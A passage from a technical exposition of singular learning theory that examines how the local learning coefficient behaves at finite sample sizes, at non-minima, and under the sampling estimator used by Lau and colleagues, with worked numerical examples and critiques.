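A network has many directions, and each may change its exponent at a different sample size. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with loss a_j w_j² + w_j⁴, and the coefficients a_j are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 0.0001. Direction j switches at roughly n = 1/a_j², so the switches are spread between n = 1 and n = 100 million. The true λ is 500. The effective coefficient is about 376 at n = 10,000 and 437 at n = 1,000,000, and it gains roughly 30 with each tenfold increase in data. Over any range of n that an experiment could cover, it would climb steadily, with no plateau from which to read off λ.

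Purely quadratic directions behave similarly once the prior is included. With a Gaussian prior of precision p, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ nh/(nh + p) to the effective coefficient. This contribution is close to zero when the data barely constrain the direction. Twice the sum of these contributions is David MacKay's count of effective parameters, which rises with n as the data constrain flatter and flatter directions.

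Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give an upper bound on this count. They prove that the rank of the matrix of second derivatives at a local minimum of the population loss, the number of directions with positive curvature, is at most twice the local learning coefficient λ. The proof changes coordinates so that the loss splits into a sum of squares over the curved directions and a remainder over the others. The squares contribute half the rank to λ, and the remainder cannot lower it. MacKay's count never exceeds the rank, so at finite n, 2λ may overstate the number of constrained quadratic directions but cannot understate it. The effective coefficient, however, can exceed λ. For example, the loss w⁴/(w² + 0.0001) has no curvature at its minimum and has λ = 1/4, but its effective coefficient is close to 1/2 at small n.

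### Networks that fit the noise

So far the population loss has determined where the posterior goes. In an overparameterised network the training loss may have quite different minimisers.

A network with d weights and one output that fits n training examples exactly satisfies n equations in d unknowns. When d is larger than n, the solutions typically form a set of dimension d − n. If the training outputs contain noise, the weights in this set reproduce it, so they do not minimise the population loss L. The minimisers of L compute the best available function, which does not fit the noise, so the two sets need not overlap.

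Training losses close to zero are common in practice. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, most of the training losses fell to zero while the test accuracies differed. Their definition of the local learning coefficient requires a minimum of L, but in applications they use weights that minimise L_n and measure the loss around those weights on the same data. They acknowledge that this loses something, but report no adverse effects in their experiments.

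Interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly, also breaks a step in the proof of the free energy formula. The proof writes the excess training loss as K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w) and relies on the fluctuation ξ_n staying bounded as n grows. In a regression with noise of variance 1, the best weights w_0 have a mean squared error of about 1 on the training data, which corresponds to a loss of 1/2 above that of an exact fit. At any interpolating weights w, therefore,

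K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w) = −1/2

Solving for ξ_n gives √n (K + 1/2)/√K, which has a minimum of √(2n) at K = 1/2. So every interpolating parameter setting has a fluctuation of at least √(2n), or 316 when n = 50,000. For comparison, the largest fluctuation in a linear regression with d parameters is about √(2d) when n is much larger than d. If the model stays fixed, √(2d) doesn't change as n grows, so exact fits to noisy data eventually become impossible. If d grows along with n, the largest fluctuation grows too, and the argument that K_n stays close to K near the optimum fails.

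Linear regression has an exact formula for the free energy, so it shows how large the error can be. Take 200 weights, 100 examples with independent standard normal inputs, outputs that are pure noise of variance 1, and a prior of variance 1/200 on each weight. The model is regular, so λ = 100 and λ log n is about 460, but the true free energy exceeds n L_n(w_0) by only about 10 on average, a complexity penalty of 32 minus a gain of 22 from fitting some of the noise. Including the constants from the curvature, the prior and the fit changes the approximation to about −169, which is also far from 10. If the numbers of weights and examples both double and the prior variance halves, the true excess doubles to about 20. Under this scaling it grows in proportion to n and has no log n term.

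### Measuring an effective dimension against n

The drift described above is something that an experiment can look for. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treated sample size as an inverse temperature and defined a learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm a physical system by one degree. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari applied the idea to neural networks. If U(n) is the expected loss on a new example after training on n examples, then

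C(n) = −n² dU/dn

When U(n) equals a constant plus λ/n, as Watanabe's theorem gives for large n, C equals λ. At smaller n, C measures how fast the test loss is falling at that n.

To estimate it, they trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, using different subsets of the data and different random seeds, and averaged the loss on held-out examples. The capacity followed a sigmoid curve in log n. At small n it was nearly flat, and different architectures had the same capacity. It then rose sharply, and for many networks it flattened again at a level that depended on the architecture. At 50,000 images, a Wide-ResNet image classifier with 298,542 weights reached a capacity of about 5,800, or 1.9% of its weights. A recurrent network with 13.5 million weights, trained on text, reached a similar value, or 0.04% of its weights.

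A constant λ would produce the flattening at large n, but the flattening is weak evidence that these networks had reached Watanabe's regime. The researchers obtained the capacities by fitting a sigmoid, which flattens by construction, although a polynomial fit gave similar estimates. One convolutional network and the other text model, an LSTM, showed no flattening at the largest sample sizes. If the Wide-ResNet's capacity stayed at 5,800, unlimited additional data would lower its test loss by only 5,800/50,000 = 0.12, from 0.43 to 0.31, which seems a small gain for a network that still misclassifies 6% of test images. On the two smallest networks, trained on handwritten digits, the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate.

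The measurement also doesn't match the definition, because the link between C and λ holds for predictions averaged over the posterior, while the experiment used the test losses of individual networks trained by SGD. When Chen, Chang and Chaudhari instead sampled from the posterior using Langevin dynamics (noisy gradient steps), they found much higher capacities, and on CIFAR-10 the curve did not flatten at large n.

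They also compared the capacity with a count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/n. As n grows, the threshold falls and the count rises. This is the same drift as in the 1,000-direction example, but researchers can measure it on a trained network. Across sample sizes, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99 for a fully connected network. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, it was 0.2 and not statistically significant.

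### Other ways to take the limit

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts Watanabe's theorem but objects to how researchers use it. "Thermodynamic" describes a limit in which some quantity becomes very large and random fluctuations average out, as they do in a litre of gas. Letting the sample size n grow while the model stays fixed is one such limit, but the network can also grow. Vaintrob argues that because networks have so many parameters, the sample size needed to guarantee Watanabe's formula can, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob grants that such worst cases are often too pessimistic, and asks in which problems and at what scales the formula describes Bayesian learning well.

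Part of the argument is that singularities are fragile. Researchers usually find a singular structure in an idealised version of a network's loss, and the true loss differs from it slightly, for example because a few sigmoid neurons only approximate a polynomial. Almost any such difference removes the singularity. For instance, adding 0.01w² to w⁴ raises λ from 1/4 to the regular value of 1/2 but hardly changes the posterior at n = 1,000. The exact theorem then gives a number that has little to do with the behaviour the researcher wanted to explain. Symmetries built into the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, are exact and survive, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with the singularity-like behaviour seen in measurements.

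Vaintrob's main example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a prime P. Networks trained on this task often show "grokking", which means they fit the training examples early and start to answer new ones correctly much later. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyses a Bayesian posterior for this task in a limit where P, the width of the network and the number of examples all grow at fixed relative rates. Each neuron's weights then behave like independent draws from a common distribution. The negative logarithm of this distribution's density is P times a fixed function, up to a normalising constant, so P is the large number that sharpens the transition.

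As the assumed noise in the data falls, which has much the same effect as adding data, the distribution passes through three stages. At first all the neurons fluctuate around zero. Then some settle on useful frequencies while others remain near zero. In the last stage all of them have settled. With P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the calculated range for the second stage is between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175.

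Vaintrob concludes from this kind of calculation that, to first order, the free energy is the number of neurons times an integral over the distribution of a single neuron's weights, and is not determined by the neighbourhood of any singularity. Such an integral can be any real number, whereas a learning coefficient is always rational.

The evidence for modular addition is fairly indirect. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically and compared the result with another researcher's earlier experiments. They used all pairs of numbers as data and added an unusual sixth-power weight penalty that simplifies the mathematics. They also replaced sums over examples with integrals, which removes the gap between training and test performance, so the theory describes the sudden learning of features but not the delay known as grokking.

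Their direct test used a different task, in which a network learned a cubic function of its inputs. The smallest version had 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, or about 35 weights per example. In larger versions, the number of weights grew faster than the number of examples. They trained 200 networks at each size with noisy gradients until the weights settled into the posterior, and the measured distribution of a neuron's weights came closer to the prediction as the problem grew. So a Bayesian theory works for at least one network with far more weights than data, in a limit where Watanabe's formula is not guaranteed to hold.

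*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern. It lets the width of recurrent and ordinary deep networks go to infinity while the noise in the posterior shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. As the width increases, its predictions of how similar a network's responses are to different inputs, or at different times, better match networks trained by Langevin dynamics. In recurrent networks, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues find a transition whose position depends on the strength of the training signal relative to the prior scale of the weights. They also list theories in which the width and the number of examples grow in proportion, the limit illustrated by the regression with 200 weights and 100 examples.

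Vaintrob's other example is the approximation of a weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones, as in LoRA, an efficient method of adapting trained networks. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Watanabe's formula gives a reduced learning coefficient when some singular values are exactly zero, and it becomes accurate once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest non-zero value. Vaintrob reports that in real networks the i-th singular value falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.4 and n = 100, the threshold 1/√n = 0.1 is at about the 316th value. The 300th is 0.102 and the 330th is 0.098, so there is no clear gap between the values that count as zero and those that do not. Vaintrob says that the formula fails badly here, even in its predicted dependence on n, but omits most of the mathematics,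 so this case is less well supported than the theories with published derivations.

### Whether the leading terms can still rank regions

Researchers who use the theory can accept much of this and reply that they seldom need the free energy itself. They need to know which of two regions has more posterior probability, and errors common to both regions cancel. If the dropped constant is the same multiple of λ in every region, say κλ, then the free energy is n L + λ(log n + κ). The formula without κ still ranks regions of equal loss correctly. When the losses differ, the posterior still moves from the simpler region to the more complex one, but at a different sample size than the formula predicts. The two-region example has this form, with 200 = 4 × 50.

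The reply fails if the constants do not increase with λ. If two regions have equal loss and learning coefficients of 50 and 60, but the constant for the first is larger by 120, the posterior favours the region with the higher coefficient until log n reaches 12, at about 163,000 examples. The theorem does not rule this out for a particular network.

The best evidence for the reply comes from a very small model. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 18 parameters that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. They note a "fundamental tension" in using an asymptotic formula to compare regions at a finite sample size n, and fold the smaller terms into a constant for each region. The formula predicted that the posterior would move between two arrangements of the weights at about n = 600. When they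 sampled the posterior, the move occurred between n = 600 and n = 700.

This is a success for the formula, but there were more than 30 examples per parameter at the transition, so the result is weak evidence about networks with more parameters than data. Constants also mattered in this small model. Without them, the published losses (0.06874 and 0.04819) and learning coefficients (7 and 8.5) imply that the two free energies would cross near n = 445.

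Vaintrob defends the empirical work differently, arguing that measurements of the kind Lau and colleagues introduced estimate something like a heat capacity, which is meaningful at any sample size, whether or not a singularity explains its value. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that such estimates track the complexity of the solution in modular addition and distinguish networks that generalise from networks that memorise. On this view, the estimates can rank solutions by complexity even where the theorem does not give their values.

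Deep linear networks would allow a sharper test because their exact learning coefficients are known. A researcher could choose two regions, compute the free energy of each by sampling at a series of temperatures, and repeat this for datasets with between 0.1 and 100 examples per parameter. The leading terms are adequate if they correctly predict the favoured region at every dataset size, even for pairs chosen so that the region with the lower λ has the larger constant. Repeating the test at several widths would show whether the dropped constants grow as fast as λ. Where λ is unknown, plotting n times the posterior mean of the excess loss against n would at least show whether the effective coefficient has levelled off.

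## The learning coefficient at a point that is not a minimum

The effective coefficient in the previous section describes a loss around a minimum, but a trained network is rarely at one. The training loss L_n and the population loss have different minimisers, so a run that fits its data perfectly usually ends where the population loss still slopes. With weight decay, training minimises L_n(w) + α|w|², and at a minimum of that sum the gradient of L_n is −2αw, which has size 0.2 when α = 0.01 and the weights have norm 10. Researchers also measure networks at checkpoints saved during training, when the loss may still be falling quickly.

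### What happens to the exponent

Suppose the population loss L has a nonzero gradient g at w*. Within a small ball around w*, the loss is close to L(w*) + g·(w − w*), so it is lower than L(w*) in about half of the ball and higher in the rest. V(ε) is the volume of the weights in the ball with L(w) < L(w*) + ε, which are the lower half plus a layer of thickness about ε/|g|. As ε shrinks, the layer vanishes and V(ε) tends to about half the ball's volume instead of zero, so the exponent of ε is 0.

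An obvious fix is to measure the volume of weight vectors with |L(w) − L(w*)| < ε instead. These form a slab of thickness 2ε/|g|, where g is the gradient at w*. The slab's volume is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 however many weights the network has. By comparison, a regular minimum in a model with a million weights has an exponent of 500,000.

A saddle point has the same problem, even though its gradient is zero. For L = w_1² − w_2², the region below L(0) + ε tends to the set where w_1² ≤ w_2², which is half of any disc around the origin, so the exponent is again 0. The area where |L(w) − L(0)| < ε is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so using the absolute value gives an exponent of 1. Flatter saddles can give lower values, such as 1/3 for the loss w³. The exponent cannot exceed 1 if the loss takes values both above and below L(w*) near w*.

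In the model y = abx, a small displacement from a minimum is enough to change the exponent. When the truth is pure noise and n = 10,000, a run may end at a = b = 0.1, where the population loss is only 0.00005 above its minimum. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the weights with a lower loss than this endpoint fill 5.6% of the area. The region within a given tolerance of the endpoint's loss therefore can't shrink below 5.6% as the tolerance goes to 0. This makes the exponent 0, even though the nearby crossing at a = b = 0 has λ = 1/2.

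### What the standard estimator returns on a slope

The formula for the usual estimate gives a number at any weights, including those where the definition fails. Lau and colleagues sample weights from a tempered posterior with a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*, whose density is proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), and compute

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

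Suppose that the loss is purely linear, L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + g·(w − w*). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−(γ/2) |w − w* + nβ g/γ|² + a constant

The samples therefore follow a Gaussian centred at w* − nβ g/γ, with variance 1/γ in each direction. Their average loss is nβ|g|²/γ below L_n(w*), so

λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ

With nβ = 30, |g| = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the estimate is −9, which cannot be a volume exponent because it is negative. The centre of the samples is then 30 units from w*, and few real losses are linear over that distance. With γ = 100, the centre is only 0.003 units from w* and the estimate is −0.0009.

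Real losses also curve. In a direction with curvature h ≥ 0 and gradient component g_i, the same calculation with P = nβh + γ gives

nβh/(2P) − ((nβ g_i)²/P) × (1 − nβh/(2P))

The first term is the direction's contribution at a minimum. The second is the effect of the slope, which lowers the estimate by at most (nβ g_i)²/γ. If the curvature terms add up to 20 and the slope terms to 9, the estimator returns 11, which looks plausible. A researcher can check for this error by computing the gradient on a large batch and comparing (nβ)²|g|²/γ with the estimate.

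At a saddle point, the downward directions have h < 0 and contribute negative amounts to the estimated learning coefficient. For example, a direction with h = −1 contributes −0.21 when nβ = 30 and γ = 100. If nβ|h| exceeds γ, the pull toward the saddle point is too weak to hold the sampler, which moves downhill until the loss curves up again.

### Negative estimates in practice

Estimates of the learning coefficient are sometimes negative. Lau and colleagues say this can happen because the weights are not near a local minimum of the population loss, or because the sampler moves from a minimum into a region with lower loss. A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the starting weights can prevent the second problem. They warn that with a smaller step size or shorter chain the sampler may explore too little, and that a strong pull can make it insensitive to the geometry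 of the loss.

In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They say that such cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. This catches estimates that are obviously wrong, but not those that a slope has lowered from, say, 20 to 11. The missed errors matter most for their runs with weight decay, because they sampled on the cross-entropy loss without the penalty, and that loss would have a nonzero gradient at the endpoints of those runs even after perfect convergence.

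The short chains in these experiments may have kept the problem small. In the learning-rate comparison, each chain ran for 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ with γ = 1. On a linear loss, such a chain covers only about 0.03% of the distance to its long-run average position. If n is the full 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. A gradient of size 0.01 would then give an estimate of about −2,100 once the sampler had settled, but only about −0.6 after 3,000 steps.

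Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the coefficient along 400 SGD trajectories of their 18-parameter network. They used the same sampler settings throughout and got negative values at some of the most singular critical points. A plot of the sampler's loss shows one chain moving to weights with lower loss and staying there. They then ran ten chains at each known critical point, discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, and chose step sizes by hand so that most chains passed.

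After this tuning, all the estimates were zero or positive, and Chen and colleagues report that the order of the estimates agrees with the theory. The step sizes ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the critical points with the highest loss to 5 × 10⁻⁵ at those with the lowest, while the number of steps stayed at 10,000. Lau and colleagues warn that a step size that is too small leads to underestimates. Some of the increase in the estimates as the loss falls may therefore come from the larger step sizes.

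*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a negative estimate means the sampler spent much of its time at weights with a lower loss than w*, so w* is not the minimum of its neighbourhood. The estimate can still be positive when w* is not a minimum, because the curvature terms can outweigh the slope.

### Treating the endpoint as close enough

The simplest response is to assume that the endpoint is near a true minimum and that the estimate describes that minimum. There is a clear test of whether it is near enough. If the sampler settles around a minimum with loss L_min, then

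λ̂ = (the estimate at that minimum) − nβ (L_n(w*) − L_min)

If an endpoint's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the estimate of λ is too low by 0.3 when nβ = 30, and by 46 when nβ = 4,600. For this error to be small relative to λ, the gap in loss must be much smaller than λ/(nβ). Nobody knows the minimum loss L_min exactly, but a researcher can approximate it by running gradient descent on all the data from the endpoint until the loss stops falling. If the gap is small enough, the theory's local formulas apply to the nearby minimum under their usual conditions.

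Lau and colleagues support this response with experiments on deep linear networks, where estimates at weights found by SGD matched the known coefficients about as well as estimates at exact minimisers. But these experiments avoid the difficulty, because the training outputs contained no noise and there were at least 100,000 examples for networks with at most 3,000 inputs. Any weights that fit the training data exactly therefore also compute the true linear map, which makes them global minimisers of the population loss. Networks that fit noisy data, or whose training stops early, lack this property.

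Even recent theorems about training require exact minimisers. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how noisy gradient descent moves along a set of minimisers where the learning coefficient varies from point to point. The result also covers connected sets of local minimisers. Larsson leaves open whether some extended notion of singularity could describe movement along sets of near-minimisers, the case that matters for real training.

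The assumption that a network is near a minimum is most plausible during long plateaus in training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define the coefficient at a minimiser but follow its estimate throughout training on modular addition. They use the theory to describe the shape of the loss on a fixed dataset, and do not treat training time as sample size. A network that has memorised its examples has a training loss near zero for a long time before it generalises, so its loss is probably close to that of a nearby minimum both after it memorises and after it generalises. This reasoning does not apply during the transition between the two solutions.

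### Measuring checkpoints with a strong pull

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, and of a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. They acknowledge that checkpoints are typically not local minima, so the definition does not apply. To justify measuring them anyway, they cite the experiments by Lau and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues as precedents, and add that their own estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough.

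The precedents are weaker than this suggests. The first comes from networks whose endpoints were true minimisers, and the second includes negative values and discarded chains. Stable estimates show that the sampler has converged, but not what it has converged to. For example, on a linear loss, long chains with the settings above would all give −9. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same random seed at every checkpoint to smooth the curves, so some of the smoothness comes from shared noise.

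Their settings do reduce the effect of the slope. The default nβ for a million sequences is about 72,000, but for the language model they used m/log m, which is about 22 for their batch size of m = 100. The slope term grows with the square of nβ, so the smaller value shrinks it by a factor of about ten million. With γ = 100, a gradient of size 0.46 would lower the estimate by 1. However, a direction contributes half its full value only if its curvature is about 4.6, so much flatter directions contribute little.

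Making the pull stronger does not remove the bias. When γ is very large, the curvature terms add up to about nβ tr(H)/(2γ), where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures, and the slope term is (nβ)²|g|²/γ. Both shrink in proportion to 1/γ, so their ratio approaches 2nβ|g|²/tr(H). With nβ = 30, |g| = 1 and tr(H) = 100, the slope cancels 60% of the curvature's contribution at large γ.

In this limit the estimator also measures average curvature instead of degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues did not reach that limit in the regression transformer, at least not throughout training. After about step 20,000 the estimated coefficient kept rising while the curvature, which they measured by its sum and its largest values, began to fall. The gradient could explain part of this difference, since it affects only the estimate.

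One could instead treat the Gaussian pull as defining a new learning problem with its own prior and coefficient. Unlike the original definition, this gives a proper posterior at any w*. However, w* is not the minimum of the new problem either, because the slope shifts the minimum. Lau and colleagues show that the estimator's leading terms match the free energy of the localised problem when w* is a local minimum, but they only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work. Some condition is necessary, because a pull of fixed strength eventually fails as nβ grows. If a point one unit away has a loss 0.001 lower, a pull of γ = 1 no longer favours w* once nβ exceeds 500.

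Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function, for which the current weights are a critical point. They call an explanation of this kind an open problem. The obvious candidate is the loss with its linear part subtracted, L(w) − g·(w − w*), but the result depends on the choice of coordinates. If L = u, subtracting the linear part leaves a flat function. If we write u = v + v², the subtraction leaves v², which has exponent 1/2.

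Without such a function, the estimates might still rank weights in the right order. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which applies the estimator to individual parts of a transformer, says that weights during training are unlikely to be minima and that the values may be inaccurate, but expects their order to be correct. However, the gradient can also reverse the order. If two checkpoints would score 40 and 45 from curvature alone, and their gradients lower these scores by 2 and 12, the estimates are 38 and 33. The order is more reliable when the gradients are small or similar, which researchers can check.

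### Reading the estimate at a finite scale

The estimate can be read more modestly as a measurement of the loss around w* at one scale, with no claim about the limit. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose this for interpreting networks in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define λ(ε) as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a chosen tolerance ε. For a loss such as 0.01w² + w⁴, this slope changes with ε, which they want because they regard small differences in the loss as noise.

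This reading also makes sense near an endpoint that is not quite a minimum. For the model y = abx, the slope of log V(ε) over the same square is:

| Tolerance ε | Slope measured from the crossing (0, 0) | Slope measured from the endpoint (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.00005 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.000001 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The two columns agree while ε is much larger than 0.00005, the endpoint's excess loss. Below that, the endpoint's slope falls to zero, while the slope in the other column slowly approaches 1/2. A measurement at a large tolerance can therefore reflect a nearby singularity that a measurement at a small tolerance would not, but the value depends on the tolerance and on the choice of coordinates.

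On a steep slope, the problem occurs at every tolerance. One way to detect it is to compare the mean and variance of the excess loss multiplied by nβ. Both equal λ when the volume near a minimum follows a pure power law, but on the linear loss above the mean is −9 and the variance is 9. A large difference between them would indicate that the estimate is not a learning coefficient at that scale, provided that the losses come from one large fixed batch, since small batches add variance.

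### Making the endpoint a minimum by construction

The remaining response is to change the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with weights w and those of the trained network, with weights w*. This loss is never negative and is zero at w*, so w* is a global minimum however badly the trained network does its task. For language models they suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions instead.

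*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this divergence for a pretrained language model, over a fixed set of reference texts. It does so because the model is not at a minimum of next-token loss and there is no principled way to separate the slope from the geometry, as the example with v + v² illustrates. The divergence is exactly zero at w*, so the estimator needs no reference loss. It also cannot return a negative value.

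Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same divergence but measure volume directly. They move from the trained weights in random directions until the divergence exceeds a cutoff, then calculate the volume of the region from the distances. The method does not require a minimum of the training loss, so they can study networks far from one without a Gaussian pull. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random initial weights would diverge from the trained network by less than 0.01 nats. The method often gives only a lower bound on the volume. The volume includes constants that an exponent leaves out, but it is not the λ in Watanabe's formulas.

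The behavioural loss, or divergence from the trained network, is the excess population loss of a learner whose training labels come from that network. This learner can represent the true distribution exactly, so relatively finite variance holds. If the other conditions also hold, Watanabe's formulas describe how the learner learns to imitate the network. However, they do not describe learning from the original data, so the new coefficient cannot replace λ in the comparison of regions A and B, which depends on how well each region predicts the real labels.

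The behavioural coefficient can be lower than the ordinary one. Bushnaq and colleagues state that it never is, because matching every output is a stricter requirement than matching the average loss, but the coefficient also depends on how quickly the loss rises. For example, a network with one weight w, output w² and target −1 has ordinary loss (w² + 1)². This is quadratic near its minimum at w = 0, so λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss measured from w = 0 is w⁴, so its coefficient is 1/4. The two losses coincide when the network fits its targets exactly.

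A more serious limitation is that the exact behavioural exponent is the same at almost every endpoint. In a network with smooth analytic activations, the rank of the Fisher information matrix equals its maximum, r, except on a set of zero volume. With random initial weights and almost any learning rate, a finite number of gradient steps has probability zero of ending in that set. Where the rank is r, r directions change the network's function to first order and the others leave it unchanged, so the exponent is r/2. A network that memorises and one that generalises would then have the same exponent.

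The behavioural loss is therefore informative only at a finite tolerance. In the one-weight example with a target of 0, the ordinary loss is w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If training stops at w = 0.05, the behavioural loss is (w² − 0.0025)², which has exponent 1/2. At tolerances well above 0.000006, its slope is again about 1/4, which reflects the nearby singularity. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an effective parameter count as 2λ(ε) for the behavioural loss. They leave the choice of ε open, but suggest it could be about as large as the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random seeds.

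## How the local learning coefficient is estimated by sampling

Most of the estimates in the previous sections come from one formula:

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

Lau and colleagues derived the estimator from Watanabe's free energy formula by replacing quantities that can't be computed with ones that can. Theorems support some of these replacements, but others rely on a conjecture or were made for convenience.

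| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Divide the free energy of a ball around w* by log n | Theorem, under Watanabe's conditions |
| Replace the free energy with an average loss at β = 1/log n | Theorem, for exact sampling from a compact region |
| Replace the loss at the population minimum with the loss at the trained weights | Engineering |
| Replace the ball with a Gaussian pull of strength γ | Conjecture |
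| Replace exact sampling with Langevin steps | Engineering |
| Replace the full dataset with minibatches | Engineering |

### From the free energy to an average loss

Rearranging the free energy formula for a ball B around w* gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealised estimator:

(F_n(B) − n L_n(w*)) / log n

This estimate converges to the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the sample size n grows, because the terms that the formula drops grow more slowly than log n. However, F_n(B) is the logarithm of an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, so it is infeasible to compute for any large network.

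Watanabe found a way around the integral. Let E_β denote the average over the tempered posterior. The derivative with respect to β of the free energy at inverse temperature β is E_β[n L_n], so

F_n = ∫ E_β[n L_n] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1

Evaluating this directly would require sampling at many temperatures. But E_β[n L_n] decreases as β increases, so the expectation equals F_n at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proves that this β, multiplied by log n, converges to 1 in probability. A single sampling run at β = 1/log n therefore approximates the free energy. This approximation is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), and substituting it for F_n in the idealised estimator gives the formula for λ̂.

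The formula works because of the volume law. If K is the excess loss and the volume of weights with K < ε is proportional to ε^λ, then under the tempered posterior, apart from sampling noise, t = nβK has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ. The volume law's constant factor cancels here, but in the idealised estimator it leaves an error that shrinks only as 1/log n.

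Sampling noise changes the exponent from −t to −t + √(βt) ξ_n, where ξ_n is the fluctuation from the proof of the free energy formula. A small β damps the noise. Watanabe's theorem then implies

λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) + O_P(1/log n)

where λ̂ uses the loss at the population minimum w_0, and U_n is a random number with mean zero. Its variance is below 1 if the model can represent the true distribution. For λ = 50 and n = 10,000, this term has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6. It is zero for regular models and some singular ones, but Watanabe's condition for it to vanish fails for the three-parameter network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

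*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that WBIC has no counterpart to the free energy's −(m − 1) log log n term. WBIC therefore overestimates the free energy when the multiplicity m exceeds 1, but the omission helps in estimating λ. For the loss a²b² with a and b each between −1 and 1, a uniform prior and no sampling noise, the true λ is 0.5. At n = 10,000, the idealised estimator gives 0.33 and the average-loss formula gives 0.39. At n = one trillion, they give 0.41 and 0.46.

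The exact value β = 1/log n matters for the free energy but matters less for λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a local version of the theorem for reinforcement learning, where the regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) replaces the loss. The average converges to λ for any β that tends to zero slowly enough that nβ grows without limit. At an optimal policy, β need not tend to zero, because the sampling noise vanishes there under the paper's assumptions.

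### Subtracting the loss at the trained weights

Watanabe's theorem subtracts the loss at w_0, which nobody knows. Researchers instead subtract the loss at the trained weights ŵ, using the same data for training and for estimation. Since training lowers the loss on those data, this typically raises the estimate, by

(n L_n(w_0) − n L_n(ŵ)) / log n

In a regular model that contains the truth, the numerator averages d/2 for large n, and substituting ŵ for w_0 improves the estimate. With a flat prior and a quadratic loss, subtracting the loss at w_0 gives an average estimate of d/2 − d/(2 log n), while subtracting the loss at ŵ gives exactly d/2.

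This cancellation does not occur in singular models. Watanabe notes that the numerator is much larger than d/2 in that case and warns against the substitution when evaluating models. If the model is fixed and its parameter space is compact, the numerator stays bounded as n grows, so the error eventually disappears. A network that interpolates its training data is far from that limit. If it fits noise of variance 1 exactly, its training loss is about 0.5 below that of w_0, and at n = 50,000 the formula above gives about 2,300.

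Watanabe also gives an estimate that needs no reference loss. It uses two inverse temperatures, β_1 and β_2, both proportional to 1/log n:

(E_β1[n L_n] − E_β2[n L_n]) / (1/β_1 − 1/β_2)

This estimator also converges to λ. It requires sampling at a second temperature, and the difference between two noisy averages can itself be noisy, but an error in the reference loss cannot affect the estimate.

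### A Gaussian pull in place of a ball

The local theorem applies to a ball around w*. The ball's hard boundary makes sampling awkward, so Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian prior centred at w*. They report that Watanabe's proof extends to this case and gives n L_n(w*) and λ̃ log n as the leading terms of the free energy, where λ̃ is the learning coefficient under the Gaussian prior. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC, but this has not been proved.

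Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that there is also a gap in the choice of prior, since Watanabe's theorem requires a prior with compact support and a Gaussian is positive everywhere.

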